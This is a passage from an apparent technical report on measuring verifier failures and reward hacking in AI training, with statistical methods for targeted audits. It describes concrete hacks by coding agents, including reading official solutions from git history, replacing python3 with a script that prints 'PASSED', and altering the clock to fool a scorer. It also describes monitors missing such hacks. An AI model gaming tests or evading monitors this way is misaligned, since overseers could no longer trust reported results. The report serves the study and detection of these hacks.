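| 50% | 1% | 1,098 | 100 | 46 |
| 50% | 5% | 5,090 | 100 | 9.8 |
| 96% | 1% | 1,006 | 8 | 4.0 |

When failures are rare, a verifier that wrongly rejects even a few percent of correct outputs will fill the auditors' list with them. These only take up the auditors' time, since a person can recognise that they are correct, but failures that both verifiers accept never reach the list.

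*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used stricter tests as the second verifier. For each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a language model first wrote tests for code that the original tests didn't exercise. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that still passed, and more tests to reject them. In one task, a database password had to be converted to text before use. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

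The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.78%) of 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted. Two of the researchers examined 100 of the rejected patches and sorted them by cause: 47 had faulty logic, 35 were incomplete fixes, and the rest had smaller problems. They did this to classify the errors, so it was not an independent check on whether each rejection was fair.

A separate inspection of all 500 tasks found 53 with new tests that were too strict because they required details of the official solution that the task didn't ask for. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before counting. Without those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches falls to 1,683, or 15.2% of all accepted patches.

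Tests written by language models need this kind of inspection. When Rajan had a model write tests to close the loopholes in weak test suites, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result failed on the official solution. Running each new test on a known correct solution is an easy way to catch such mistakes, but it cannot reveal a test that accepts that solution and rejects other correct ones.

In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) looked directly for disagreement with the official solution. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model two patches for the same issue, one from a coding agent and one from the project's developers, and asks for a test that one passes and the other fails. This is *differential testing*, which needs no separate statement of the right answer because it only looks for different behaviour. PatchDiff flagged 260 (29.6%)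 of 877 accepted patches from three agents.

Reviewers read 77 of the flagged patches and found that 22 were definitely wrong and four were correct. They couldn't judge the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify which behaviour was right. The failure rate among the flagged patches could therefore be anywhere from 29% to 95%. Auditors who rely on such flags may also spend much of their time on patches they can't judge, as happened with about two thirds of the patches here.

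Wang and colleagues did not read any unflagged patches, but running more tests showed that some were wrong. The benchmark normally runs only some of each project's tests. When the researchers ran every test, 68 of the 877 patches failed, including 23 that PatchDiff had not flagged. They added these 23 to their extrapolation from the hand-read sample and estimated that 11% of all accepted patches were wrong. That estimate does not count as wrong any of the uncertain patches, or any of the 594 patches that passed the developers' tests and were not flagged by PatchDiff.

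This kind of comparison misses errors that both verifiers share. If an agent's patch and the official patch mishandle an input in the same way, PatchDiff finds no difference. Two model judges may also misread an ambiguous task in the same way or overlook the same kind of bug.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured how often judges share errors by comparing ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts gave the same wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second model of Jev's type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive judges from the same three companies repeated the errors too.

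Some of these shared errors may only reflect a stricter reading of the rating scale, since Jev and the language-model judges all gave lower scores on average than the human raters on six of seven sets of graded ratings. Even so, the result is evidence against expecting independent verdicts from a judge just because it has a different design. Jev's uncertainty would not have exposed these errors either, because they were its most confident ones. A second verifier is more likely to add information if it uses a different kind of evidence, for example by running the program when the first verifier only reads it.

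### Unusual behaviour

The signals described so far depend on a verifier's judgement, which may be wrong about a hack that nobody anticipated. In one case, coding agents used `git log` to find the official solution in a project's saved history. When researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 such an action, it called the command routine and recognised the problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit. Auditors can instead look for behaviour that is unusually common in one group of runs and decide for themselves whether it is a hack.

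Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, built a tool for this. It splits each run into single actions, such as one command, and a language model summarises the purpose of each action without details of the project. The tool converts the summaries into numerical vectors and places them on a two-dimensional map, where similar actions lie close together. For each group g, such as all runs by one model, it estimates the density of actions at every point on the map and calculates

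difference at a point = density of group g − average density of the other groups

A large positive difference means the behaviour is typical of group g and rare elsewhere. The tool then suggests a reading order that favours such actions but limits how many come from the same place, so a reviewer doesn't read the same behaviour repeatedly.

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on three collections of runs. In two of them, some agents had copied solutions from a project's history. In the third, based on the benchmark ImpossibleBench, agents could pass the tasks only by cheating. The table gives the average position of the first confirmed hack in the reading order.

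| Collection | Hodoscope | Without the comparison between groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 62 | 91 |
| SWE-bench runs by iQuest | 3 | 4 | 29 |

Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two, starting with the actions most typical of the group itself was almost as effective.

The Commit0 hack was a new discovery. Agents in this benchmark must rewrite code that its designers removed, but the old code was still in the project's history. After the maintainers deleted that history, the score of one model, MiniMax-M2.5, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%.

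Two choices in the test limit how far the measured positions generalise. The researchers identified hits with fixed rules that matched hacks they already knew about, such as editing test files or searching a project's history. The rules could not detect any other hack, so the test measures how quickly a reviewer reaches a known problem, not how many unknown ones the tool would reveal. The researchers also searched only the group that contained the hack, whereas an auditor who doesn't know which of five models is cheating might have to read the start of five lists.

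The hacks were also common. They made up 1.1% of the group's actions on ImpossibleBench, and the history searches made up 2.0% of iQuest's actions. Zhong and colleagues warn that a hack found in very few runs may not form a visible cluster. The comparison also doesn't help much if a hack is equally common in every group. In a training run, a developer could compare the current model with an earlier version, which should reveal a hack that has spread since then, but a hack that was already common at the start would appear in both groups.

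A user's behaviour can also help auditors find failures. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes how OpenAI searched ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. One user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, and the model assumed it should delete entire rows. The mistake became apparent only from the user's annoyed reply after running the macro.

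A doubled rate is a weak signal compared with a lift of 10 or 16. Language models identified both the change in mood and the violations, so people did not confirm the doubling case by case. The signal misses any error that leaves the user content, such as a wrong answer that sounds convincing. It is also unavailable for most training on mathematics and code, where no user reads or replies to the output.

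## Why targeted audits misstate the overall failure rate

The better a signal is at directing auditors to failures, the less the outputs they read resemble the run as a whole. The *pooled rate*, the number of failures found divided by the number of outputs audited, therefore overstates the failure rate. In the running example, auditors who read 400 flagged outputs and 100 ordinary ones find about 8.1 failures on average. The pooled rate is 1.6%, although only 0.2% of accepted outputs are failures.

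### Where the bias comes from

Let π be an output's inclusion probability, and let y be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is correct. Each output adds π to the expected number of audits and πy to the expected number of failures found, assuming auditors recognise every failure they read. Adding these up over all outputs and dividing gives

pooled rate = average of πy / average of π

The covariance between π and y is the average of πy minus the product of the two separate averages. Since the average of y is the true failure rate p,

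pooled rate − p = covariance of π and y / average of π

For an audit of fixed size, this is exactly how far off the pooled rate is on average. In the running example, π is 8% for a flagged output (400/5,000), about 0.105% for an ordinary one (100/95,000) and 0.5% on average. The average of πy is 8.1/100,000, or 0.000081, and the product of the averages of π and y is 0.005 × 0.002, or 0.00001. Subtracting gives a covariance of 0.000071, and dividing that by the average π, 0.005, gives a bias of 1.42 percentage points.

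The bias is zero if every output has the same chance of an audit, or if the signal does not predict failure. It is negative if auditors favour outputs that are less likely to be wrong, perhaps because short, tidy programs are quicker to read.

Auditors can also create the bias without using a signal. Suppose they start with 500 random audits but, whenever they find a failure, read the other 15 accepted rollouts of the same task. If 30% of those are also failures, each discovery adds 4.5 more failures on average. The pooled failure rate is then about 1%, five times the true rate.

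Running more audits does not correct the error. With 8 failures in 500 audits, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.7% to 3.1%. Ten times as many audits with the same four-to-one split would find about 81 failures, and the interval would narrow to between 1.3% and 2.0%. Neither interval contains the true rate, and the narrower one makes the wrong estimate look more certain. Meng (2018) calls this the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves") in *Statistical paradises and paradoxes in big data (I)*.

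Meng's version of the formula, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) reviews, applies to any sample that someone has already drawn:

error of the pooled rate = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of outputs audited, σ is the standard deviation of y, and ρ is the correlation between being audited and being a failure. In the running example, the square root is 14.1 and σ is 0.045, so a correlation of 0.023 produces the error of 1.42 points. The pooled rate from these 500 audits has about the same mean squared error as the rate from nine random audits. In Meng's example, from surveys about the 2016 US presidential election, the same effect cuts a sample's effective size by 99.98%, to about 400 random responses.

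### Counting unaudited outputs as correct

Dividing the number of failures found by the number of accepted outputs instead understates the failure rate. The 8.1 failures are 0.0081% of 100,000 outputs, about a twenty-fifth of the true rate, because the calculation treats all 99,500 unaudited outputs as correct. The table shows both figures for the ways of splitting 500 audits compared earlier, with a true rate of 0.2% in every row.

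| Flagged / ordinary audits | Failures found / outputs audited | Failures found / all accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| About 25 / 475 (random) | 0.20% | 0.0010% |
| 93 / 407 | 0.46% | 0.0023% |
| 250 / 250 | 1.05% | 0.0053% |
| 400 / 100 | 1.62% | 0.0081% |
| 500 / 0 | 2.00% | 0.0100% |

The right-hand column is still a valid lower bound on the true rate. If auditors confirm failures correctly, the run contains at least as many as they found, however they chose what to read. On average, the bound equals the true rate multiplied by the average chance that a failure is selected for audit, and that chance is about 4% for the 400/100 split. The bound comes close to the true rate only when auditors examine and recognise nearly every failure. Even reading all 5,000 flagged outputs would give a bound of 0.1%, half the true rate.

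Counting every unaudited output as a failure gives an upper bound of 99.5%. Without knowing how auditors selected the outputs, nobody can rule out any failure rate between the two bounds.

### Verification bias

A targeted audit also makes the signal look better at finding failures than it is. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. To measure how well a test detects a disease, they compare its results with a more reliable check, such as a biopsy, but many patients never have the second check. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans used to look for cancer that has spread. Doctors can take a biopsy from a spot that shows up on the scan, but if the scan shows nothing, they don't know where to take one.

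The table gives the same problem for the running example, with average numbers for an audit of 400 flagged and 100 ordinary outputs.

| | Failures: all | Failures: audited | Correct: all | Correct: audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 8 | 4,900 | 392 |
| Ordinary | 100 | 0.1 | 94,900 | 99.9 |
| Share flagged | 50% | 98.7% | 4.9% | 79.7% |

The signal flags half of all failures but appears to flag 98.7% of them, because the auditors checked few outputs that it had not flagged. In about 90% of such audits, the 100 ordinary outputs would contain no failures, and the signal would appear to catch every failure. The signal also appears to flag 80% of correct outputs instead of 5%. A developer who divided the apparent 98.7% by the 5% of outputs it flags would calculate a lift of almost 20, about twice the true value.

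The failure rate within each stratum is still right on average, since 8 of 400 is 2%. De Groot and colleagues explain that this holds only if the test result alone determines which cases receive the second check. If auditors chose the flagged outputs that looked worst, the 2% would also be an overestimate.

Begg and Greenes's correction uses these within-stratum rates to fill in the unaudited part of the table. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives a hypothetical cancer screening example that shows how much the correction can change the estimated detection rate. Of 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of those have the disease. Of 400 patients with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and 5 of those have the disease. Among patients with biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. Applying each group's biopsy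 disease rate to all patients in that group gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the scan detects about 57% of cases.

The correction is much less dependable when failures are rare. In the running example, the signal's true catch rate is 50%, but auditors would find an average of only 0.1 failures among the ordinary outputs they check. If they find none, the corrected table still shows the signal catching 100% of failures. If they find one, the correction scales it up to 950, and the apparent catch rate drops below 10%.

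Which ordinary cases auditors check also matters. *Evaluating predictive screening for children's post-injury mental health* describes a study that followed up all 85 children whom a screening test had marked as at risk, but only the first 92 it had marked as low risk. Taking the first 92 may be harmless if later patients resemble earlier ones. In a training run, the first ordinary outputs come from an earlier version of the model, so auditors should sample ordinary outputs at random from the whole period they want to describe.

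A related error occurs when auditors check flagged outputs more carefully than ordinary ones. De Groot and colleagues discuss a bedside test for elbow fractures in which patients with a positive result had an X-ray and most others had only a follow-up phone call. Some patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway. When the researchers used those X-rays to correct the figures, a negative result was less reassuring than the original study had reported and fell short of the study's 97% target. Auditors who run every flagged program but only skim the ordinary ones would similarly underestimate how many failures the signal misses.

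A full review of a coding benchmark suggests how many defects flagging can miss. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) used two language-model audits to flag 200 of the benchmark's 731 tasks, then reviewed the whole set. In all, they repaired or discarded 141 tasks mainly because the tests required something the instructions didn't mention, and 94 of these came from the final review. Most of the repairs were short additions, so the audits may have missed mainly the milder defects.

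### METR's collection of hacks

In October 2025, METR released MALT, a set of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. In 103 of them, a model hacked or tried to hack without being told to. METR's staff found these runs by looking for anomalous scores, as in the o3 review, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having language models classify some transcripts. People then reviewed each one.

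Dividing the 103 hacks by the total number of transcripts gives 0.9%. Dividing them by the hacks plus the 1,014 runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless gives 9.2%. Neither figure is the rate at which models hack, because the full set includes 1,505 runs in which METR had told the model to misbehave, and the reviewers didn't choose the harmless runs in any fixed proportion to the hacks. METR warns that the label frequencies are not a meaningful measure of base rates, since some tasks can't produce an anomalous score and someone chose which runs to review.

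The first figure isn't a safe lower bound on verifier failures either, because MALT includes unsuccessful attempts. But it probably misses a lot of misbehaviour, because another 8,229 runs are only presumed harmless and METR expects about 6% of those labels to be wrong. That would be roughly 490 runs, more than twice the 184 labels in the collection for all kinds of unprompted behaviour. The 6% comes from the runs that people reviewed, so it may also have a selection bias.

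Verification bias is a concern in MALT, which METR built to test monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best monitor caught 87% of the reward hacks that an odd score, a keyword or another model had already exposed. If an equal number of hacks went unexposed by these methods, and the monitor caught 30% of those, its overall catch rate would be just under 60%. METR noticed monitors missing obvious hacks that its staff had found in other ways. In one transcript, the agent altered the clock to make its code seem a thousand times faster to the scoring program, and the monitor gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10.

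### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of the tasks it audited had flawed tests. The audit covered only the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 independent runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue they reported.

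The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks. In 49 of them, the tests required details of one particular solution. One task's tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description didn't mention, so correct programs that used another name failed. In another 26, the tests checked functionality that the description left out. The remaining seven had miscellaneous problems. Most of these flaws cause wrongful rejections, not verifier failures, so the 59.4% is almost no help in estimating how often the tests accept wrong programs.

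It doesn't describe the whole benchmark either. What it implies for all 500 tasks depends on how many of the 362 unaudited ones have similar flaws:

| Assumed flaw rate among the other 362 tasks | Flawed tasks in total | Share of all 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82 | 16.4% |
| 5% | 100 | 20.0% |
| 10% | 118 | 23.6% |
| 59.4% | 297 | 59.4% |

The first row is the lower bound. The last row is correct only if the audited tasks are typical, which is hard to believe because o3 consistently passed the other 362, and it would be unlikely to do so if their tests were unfair. Some of those 362 may still be flawed, because a model that has seen the answers can pass an unfair test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered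 the parameter from the software's release notes.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks with two language-model judges and counted a task as flawed only if both judges labeled its tests as rejecting some reasonable correct solution. They flagged 117 tasks, or 23%. On tasks that earlier human audits and agents' results had classified, the judges caught 89% of the flawed ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Correcting for both error rates hardly changes the 23%, but these rates come from clear-cut cases, and the judges may do worse on borderline ones.

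Their results also explain why OpenAI's subset had such a high rate. The judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the 30 best submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of the submissions solved. Unfair tests cause models to fail, and OpenAI selected tasks for its audit because models had failed them. In the bias formula, inclusion probability and flaws therefore have a strong positive covariance.

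Tests that are too weak should have the opposite relationship, because they make a task easier to pass. To measure verifier failures, auditors have to start from accepted outputs. *TestJack* (2026) automatically audited every accepted attempt in its collection and refuted 61 of 805 (7.6%) on SWE-bench Verified and 219 of 751 (29.2%) on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

Later papers have not always kept OpenAI's denominator. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) correctly converts the figure to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) refers to "138 o3 failures", 59.4% of which were due to flawed tests, although o3 solved some of these tasks part of the time. Rajan writes that 59.4% of failed tasks have flawed tests, without saying which model failed them. The model matters because better models solve more of the fair tasks, so the percentage of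 failed tasks with flawed tests could rise as models improve, even if the benchmark stays the same.

Rajan also reads the study's 14 hackable tasks out of 49 as "at least 28.5%" of SWE-bench Verified. Those 14 tasks support a lower bound of 2.8% for the whole benchmark, which has 500 tasks.

Extrapolation can also underestimate the failure rate. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks were invalid. It did this partly by applying the error rate among the tasks it had reviewed to other tasks that few submissions solved. The 82 tasks that OpenAI's audit found flawed already make up more than 10% of the benchmark, though the two organisations may have had different standards for what counts as a flaw.

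OpenAI's next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used a different denominator. An automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks, and engineers found 249 of those broken. OpenAI reported this as 34.1% of all 731 tasks, which treats the 445 unselected tasks as sound. Dividing by the 286 selected tasks, as the earlier audit did, would have given 87%. As a share of all tasks, confirmed problems were 16.4% in the earlier audit and 34.1% in this one, but the published figures of 59.4% and 34.1% make SWE-bench Pro look like the better benchmark.

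### When a biased sample is enough

An example from outside the run can also prove that a hack is possible. Dan and colleagues wrote a scripted agent that left the source code alone and replaced the `python3` program with a script that printed "PASSED". The original SWE-bench Pro set-up gave it full marks because the tests ran in the same sandbox the agent had used. The researchers now grade each patch in a fresh copy of the environment.

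That repair would be the same whether one agent in ten used the trick or one in a million. But the rate matters if a developer must decide which of several loopholes to close first. With the 400/100 split, a failure that triggers the signal is 76 times as likely to be audited as one that doesn't, so the raw counts would greatly exaggerate how common signal-triggering failures are.

Biased samples are also useful for training a detector, which needs far more examples of failures than random audits could supply. But the detector's probabilities will reflect the share of failures in its training data. Suppose a developer trains one on equal numbers of failures and correct outputs, and it gives a new output a 90% chance of being a failure, or odds of 9 to 1. In a run where only 0.2% of outputs are failures, those odds have to be multiplied by 0.002/0.998, which lowers the probability to about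 1.8%. This adjustment assumes that the failures in the training set resemble those in the run. METR says that its natural examples are few and lack diversity, and a detector trained on them may miss a different kind of hack.

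## Recovering the overall failure rate from a targeted audit

Auditors who know how likely they were to read each output can remove the bias in the pooled failure rate by giving more weight to failures they were less likely to read. The estimate can still be very imprecise when failures are rare.

### Two weighted estimates

If auditors find x_h failures in n_h random audits of stratum h, whose share of all outputs is W_h, the stratified estimate described earlier is

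estimate = sum over all strata of W_h × x_h / n_h

Selection within a stratum is random, so x_h / n_h on average equals the stratum's true failure rate. The weighted sum therefore on average equals the overall failure rate, however unevenly auditors divide their time between strata.

The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which dates from 1952, also works when every output has its own inclusion probability π, for example because auditors select outputs in proportion to a suspicion score. With N accepted outputs in all, it is

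estimate = (1 / N) × sum over audited failures of 1 / π

If auditors have probability π of reading a failure, it adds 1/π to the sum when they read it and nothing otherwise, so it adds π × 1/π = 1 on average. Correct outputs add nothing, so on average the sum equals the number of failures in the run. This holds even if the signal is poor or selecting one output changes the chance of selecting another.

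In the running example's 400/100 audit, π is 8% for flagged outputs and about 0.105% for ordinary ones, so each failure that auditors find represents 12.5 failures in the run if the output was flagged and 950 if it was ordinary. The two formulas give the same answer when each stratum gets a fixed number of random audits.

Weighting cannot make up for outputs that have no chance of selection. If auditors read only flagged outputs, the estimate averages 0.1%, because the 100 ordinary failures never enter the sum. It would still average 0.1% if 10,000 of the ordinary outputs were wrong. No choice of weights could reveal the difference, because the audits would look the same in both cases. Such gaps can arise by accident, for instance if the auditing tool can't open very long outputs or the logs of some rollouts are missing.

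Auditors also need to know the probability of selecting each rollout when they make the draw. If they find a failure and then read the other 15 rollouts of the same task, the probability of reading those rollouts is hard to calculate because it depended on failures they hadn't yet found. The simplest remedy is to use the extra audits for diagnosis and leave them out of the estimate.

### A typical result from 500 audits

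The 400 flagged outputs contain eight failures on average, and the 100 ordinary ones usually contain none. With those counts, the estimate is 0.05 × 8/400 + 0.95 × 0/100, or 0.1%, which is half the true rate. A single failure among the ordinary outputs would add 0.95 × 1/100, or 0.95 percentage points, to the estimate.

| Failures among 100 ordinary outputs | Chance | Estimated overall rate with eight flagged failures |
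|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.1% |
| One | 9.5% | 1.05% |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 2% or more |

These estimates average 0.2%, the true rate, but none of them is close to it. If auditors decide independently whether to read each output, the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is

variance = (1 / N²) × sum over all failures of (1 − π) / π

Each flagged failure adds 11.5 to this sum and each ordinary one adds 949, so the ordinary failures account for almost 99% of the variance. The standard error is 0.31 percentage points, the same as in the earlier comparison of audit splits.

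Auditors who estimate the standard error from their own sample will usually get a number that is much too small. When the sample contains no failures from the ordinary stratum, the usual formula assigns that stratum zero variance. If the sample also contains eight failures from the flagged stratum, the estimated standard error is 0.035 percentage points and the 95% interval is 0.03% to 0.17%, which excludes the true rate. Over many repetitions of this audit, intervals computed this way would contain the true rate only about a third of the time.

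A safer method is to calculate an upper bound for each stratum. By the rule of three, 100 audits of ordinary outputs that find no failures give an upper bound of about 3% on the ordinary failure rate. To bound the overall rate with 95% confidence, auditors can allow each stratum's bound a 2.5% chance of being wrong. The bounds are then 3.9% for flagged outputs and 3.6% for ordinary ones, and their weighted sum is about 3.6%. This is 18 times the true rate, but 100 ordinary audits are too few to support a tighter bound.

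Some analysts prefer to cap the largest weights and accept a little bias. If auditors count each ordinary failure as 200 instead of 950, the estimate averages 0.12% instead of 0.2%, but its typical error falls from 0.31 points to about 0.11. The bias is much larger when the signal misses a common hack. If a new hack appeared in 3% of ordinary outputs and never triggered the signal, the true failure rate would be about 3.05%, while the capped estimate would average 0.72%. Auditors who want to find out whether this has happened should leave the weights uncapped and read more ordinary outputs, which also lowers the weight of each failure. Under Neyman's allocation, for example, an ordinary failure counts as 233 without any cap.

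### Letting predictions steer the draws

Auditors rarely start out knowing which outputs are most likely to be wrong, but they can learn as they go. *Importance sampling* draws items with chosen, unequal probabilities and weights each result by

weight = chance of the item under ordinary random sampling / chance under the sampling actually used

In *adaptive* importance sampling, each output's chance of being selected changes as results come in. Marchant and Rubinstein developed a version for testing classifiers that an auditor could also use. A model first predicts how likely each output is to be a failure, for example from the verifier's confidence. The auditor draws a small batch that favours likely failures, labels it and uses the labels to update the model, which also changes its predictions for similar outputs. The auditor then draws the next batch using the new predictions.

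To estimate a plain failure rate, their rule draws each output with probability proportional to its predicted chance of failure. In the running example, an accurate model would at first split the draws evenly between the two strata, since each contains 100 failures. The model never predicts a zero chance of failure for an unlabelled output, so any unlabelled failure can still be drawn.

Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, because the weights come from the selection chances the auditor actually used. If the model wrongly predicts that an output is safe, the auditor will seldom draw it, but it will have a large weight when they do. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that the estimate converges to the true value as labels accumulate, as long as every output that could affect the estimate has a positive chance of selection at every stage and the variation in the weights is bounded. Giving every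 output on a fixed list a minimum chance of selection meets both conditions. The proof concerns large samples, however, and the paper's confidence intervals rely on an approximation that is doubtful when an audit has found only a few failures.

Marchant and Rubinstein also suggest making a fixed share of the draws at random, so that the same labels can later be used to estimate other quantities. The random draws also limit the weights. If a fifth of the draws are random, every output has at least a fifth of the chance of being drawn that it would have under random sampling, so no weight can exceed 5. The variance of the estimated failure rate is then at most about five times that of a purely random audit of the same size, however bad the predictions are.

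The experiments covered seven datasets and repeated each simulated evaluation 1,000 times. In most of the datasets, the class of interest was very rare. In one, a classifier had to match products across two shops' catalogues, and only about one pair in 1,000 was a match. The evaluation estimated the F1 score, which combines the share of matches the classifier finds with the share of its reported matches that are real. Random sampling had a mean squared error at least ten times that of the adaptive method. Under random sampling, this error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so matching the adaptive method would have taken at least ten times as many labels. On a dataset with two equally common classes, random sampling was competitive.

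A verifier's failure rate is the share of its results that are wrong, so it is more like a classifier's accuracy than its F1 score. The gains were generally smaller for estimating accuracy, but the estimation error still fell by a factor of ten or more on three datasets. The published scores and class sizes imply that at most about 0.13% of the classifiers' answers were wrong on those three, so large gains are possible at failure rates like the running example's.

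Large gains require a much better signal than the one in the running example, where the best split between the two strata makes 500 audits about as informative as 700 random ones, a gain of 1.4. A tenfold gain would require a signal that, for example, placed 95% of all failures among 1% of the outputs. A classifier's scores often reveal its mistakes because many lie close to its decision threshold, but a verifier's scores don't reveal the failures it accepts with full confidence.

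### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Financial auditors have a similar problem when a model predicts which records are wrong but nobody knows how accurate it is on a new company's books. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates the fraction of the recorded money that is misstated. The auditor draws and checks one transaction at a time until the confidence interval for that fraction is narrow enough. The interval must contain the true value with a chosen probability, however good or bad the predictions are.

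They construct the interval with imaginary bets. For each candidate value m of the misstated fraction, a gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against m. After each audit, the gambler's wealth changes by the factor

1 + stake × (weighted result of the audit − average result expected if m is true)

The weighted result is the misstated amount divided by the transaction's chance of being drawn. For each candidate m, a gambler starts with one unit and bets against m being the true value. If m is the true value, the weighted result has the average that the bets assume, so the bets are fair. A gambler who makes fair bets and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor discards every m against which the gambler has reached 20, so the true value is kept with at least 95% probability. That probability covers the whole series of audits, so the result is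 a confidence sequence and the auditor can stop at any time.

The bets are fair for any sampling rule whose probabilities the auditor knows before each draw. Bad predictions can widen the interval and prolong the audit, but the guarantee still holds. Unlike Marchant and Rubinstein's, these intervals are valid even for small samples.

Shekhar and colleagues use predictions in two ways. If the predictions are known to be accurate to within, say, 10%, the auditor draws transactions in proportion to recorded value multiplied by predicted error. If their accuracy is unknown, the auditor draws in proportion to value alone and uses the predictions afterwards to reduce noise in the estimate. By chance, a draw's predicted error may be higher than the average over all possible draws. Every transaction has a prediction, so the auditor can calculate this excess and subtract a multiple of it from the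 estimate. The multiple depends on how well the predictions have matched the results so far, and it shrinks towards zero if the two are uncorrelated. Statisticians call this correction a *control variate*.

Simulated audits stopped once a 95% interval was no more than five percentage points wide. Drawing every transaction with equal probability required auditing the entire ledger. Adding bounds that are certain, such as treating all unaudited money as misstated, let the audit stop sooner. Drawing transactions in proportion to their value saved many more audits, especially when a few transactions accounted for most of the money. In tests on real house prices with artificial errors, control variates reduced the number of audits further, and they helped more when the predictions' correlation with the errors was 0.82 than when it was 0.71.

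Part of this saving won't carry over to a verifier audit, where every failure counts equally. Sampling outputs in proportion to their reward would help if rewards varied widely and the developer wanted to know what share of the total reward had gone to failures.

The control variate would hardly help either. In a simple random sample, a control variate whose correlation with the outcome is ρ removes a share ρ² of the variance, so a correlation of 0.71 removes half. In the running example, the correlation between being flagged and being a failure is only 0.09, despite the lift of 10, because 98% of flagged outputs are correct. The flag would therefore remove less than 1% of the variance. A signal like this is useful for choosing which outputs to read, but it does little to improve an estimate from a random sample.

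### Batches that auditors choose deliberately

Shekhar and colleagues adapted the risk-limiting audit from elections, where its purpose is to prevent officials from certifying the wrong winner. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, contrast it with an audit that only has a high chance of finding at least one error. When voters mark paper ballots by hand, almost any large audit will find small discrepancies, so finding one doesn't help officials decide what to do. A risk-limiting audit guarantees a minimum chance of a full hand count if that count would change the outcome. Officials may stop early only if the ballots they have checked are strong enough evidence for the reported winner.

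Officials sometimes have good reason to check a particular batch of ballots, such as a machine malfunction. According to Hall and colleagues, they can check it without invalidating the audit if they treat the errors in that batch as known and base the remaining risk calculation on the other batches. A batch that officials were certain to check has an inclusion probability of 1, so it represents only itself in a weighted estimate.

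The same rule lets auditors of a verifier follow their suspicions. Suppose they pick the 400 worst-looking outputs by eye and find 30 failures, which count once each. The other 99,600 outputs need a separate random sample. If auditors check 500 of these at random and find one failure, it counts as about 199. The estimated overall failure rate is then (30 + 199) / 100,000, or 0.23%.

Hall and colleagues assume that errors in unchecked batches inflated the margin as much as possible. In February 2008 they audited a school-tax measure in Marin County that had passed by 298 votes. They left out a tiny precinct, where errors could have inflated the margin by at most 4 votes, and the provisional ballots, where the maximum was 191. Subtracting both left a margin of 103 votes. Any one of the other 16 batches could have contained an error that large, so officials randomly chose six of the eight polling-place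 batches and six of the eight postal batches to count. If exactly one batch had contained such an error, the audit would have had a 25% chance of missing it, which was the risk limit. No batch they counted was off by more than four votes, and the audit stopped.

Assuming the worst about excluded batches is practical when they are small compared with the margin, but it makes the bound too loose when the quantity being estimated is tiny. If auditors can't open 1,000 of the 100,000 accepted outputs in the running example, counting them all as failures raises the upper bound by one percentage point, which is five times the true failure rate.

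A training run also has no realistic equivalent of the full hand count, because reading all 100,000 outputs at 20 minutes each would take about 33,000 hours. If the evidence from a verifier audit is weak, the developer has to choose a response that takes less work, such as pausing the run or replacing the verifier.

### Estimating hacks before they happen

An audit can only find failures that the model has already produced. In *Early Indicators of Reward Hacking via Reasoning Interpolation* (2026), EleutherAI tried to estimate the probability of hacks that are still too rare to appear, using importance sampling on the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

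The researchers used programming problems whose verifiers each had a deliberate flaw, such as skipping all tests if the program contains a certain phrase. They fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on examples of exploits and saved copies of it along the way. They also fine-tuned a second copy, the donor, on exploits without any reasoning. When they let the donor reason, it often planned an exploit. They gave the first few words of this reasoning to the model under study, let it continue, and checked whether it exploited the flaw. Each exploit then received the weight

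weight = probability of those opening words under the studied model / their probability under the donor

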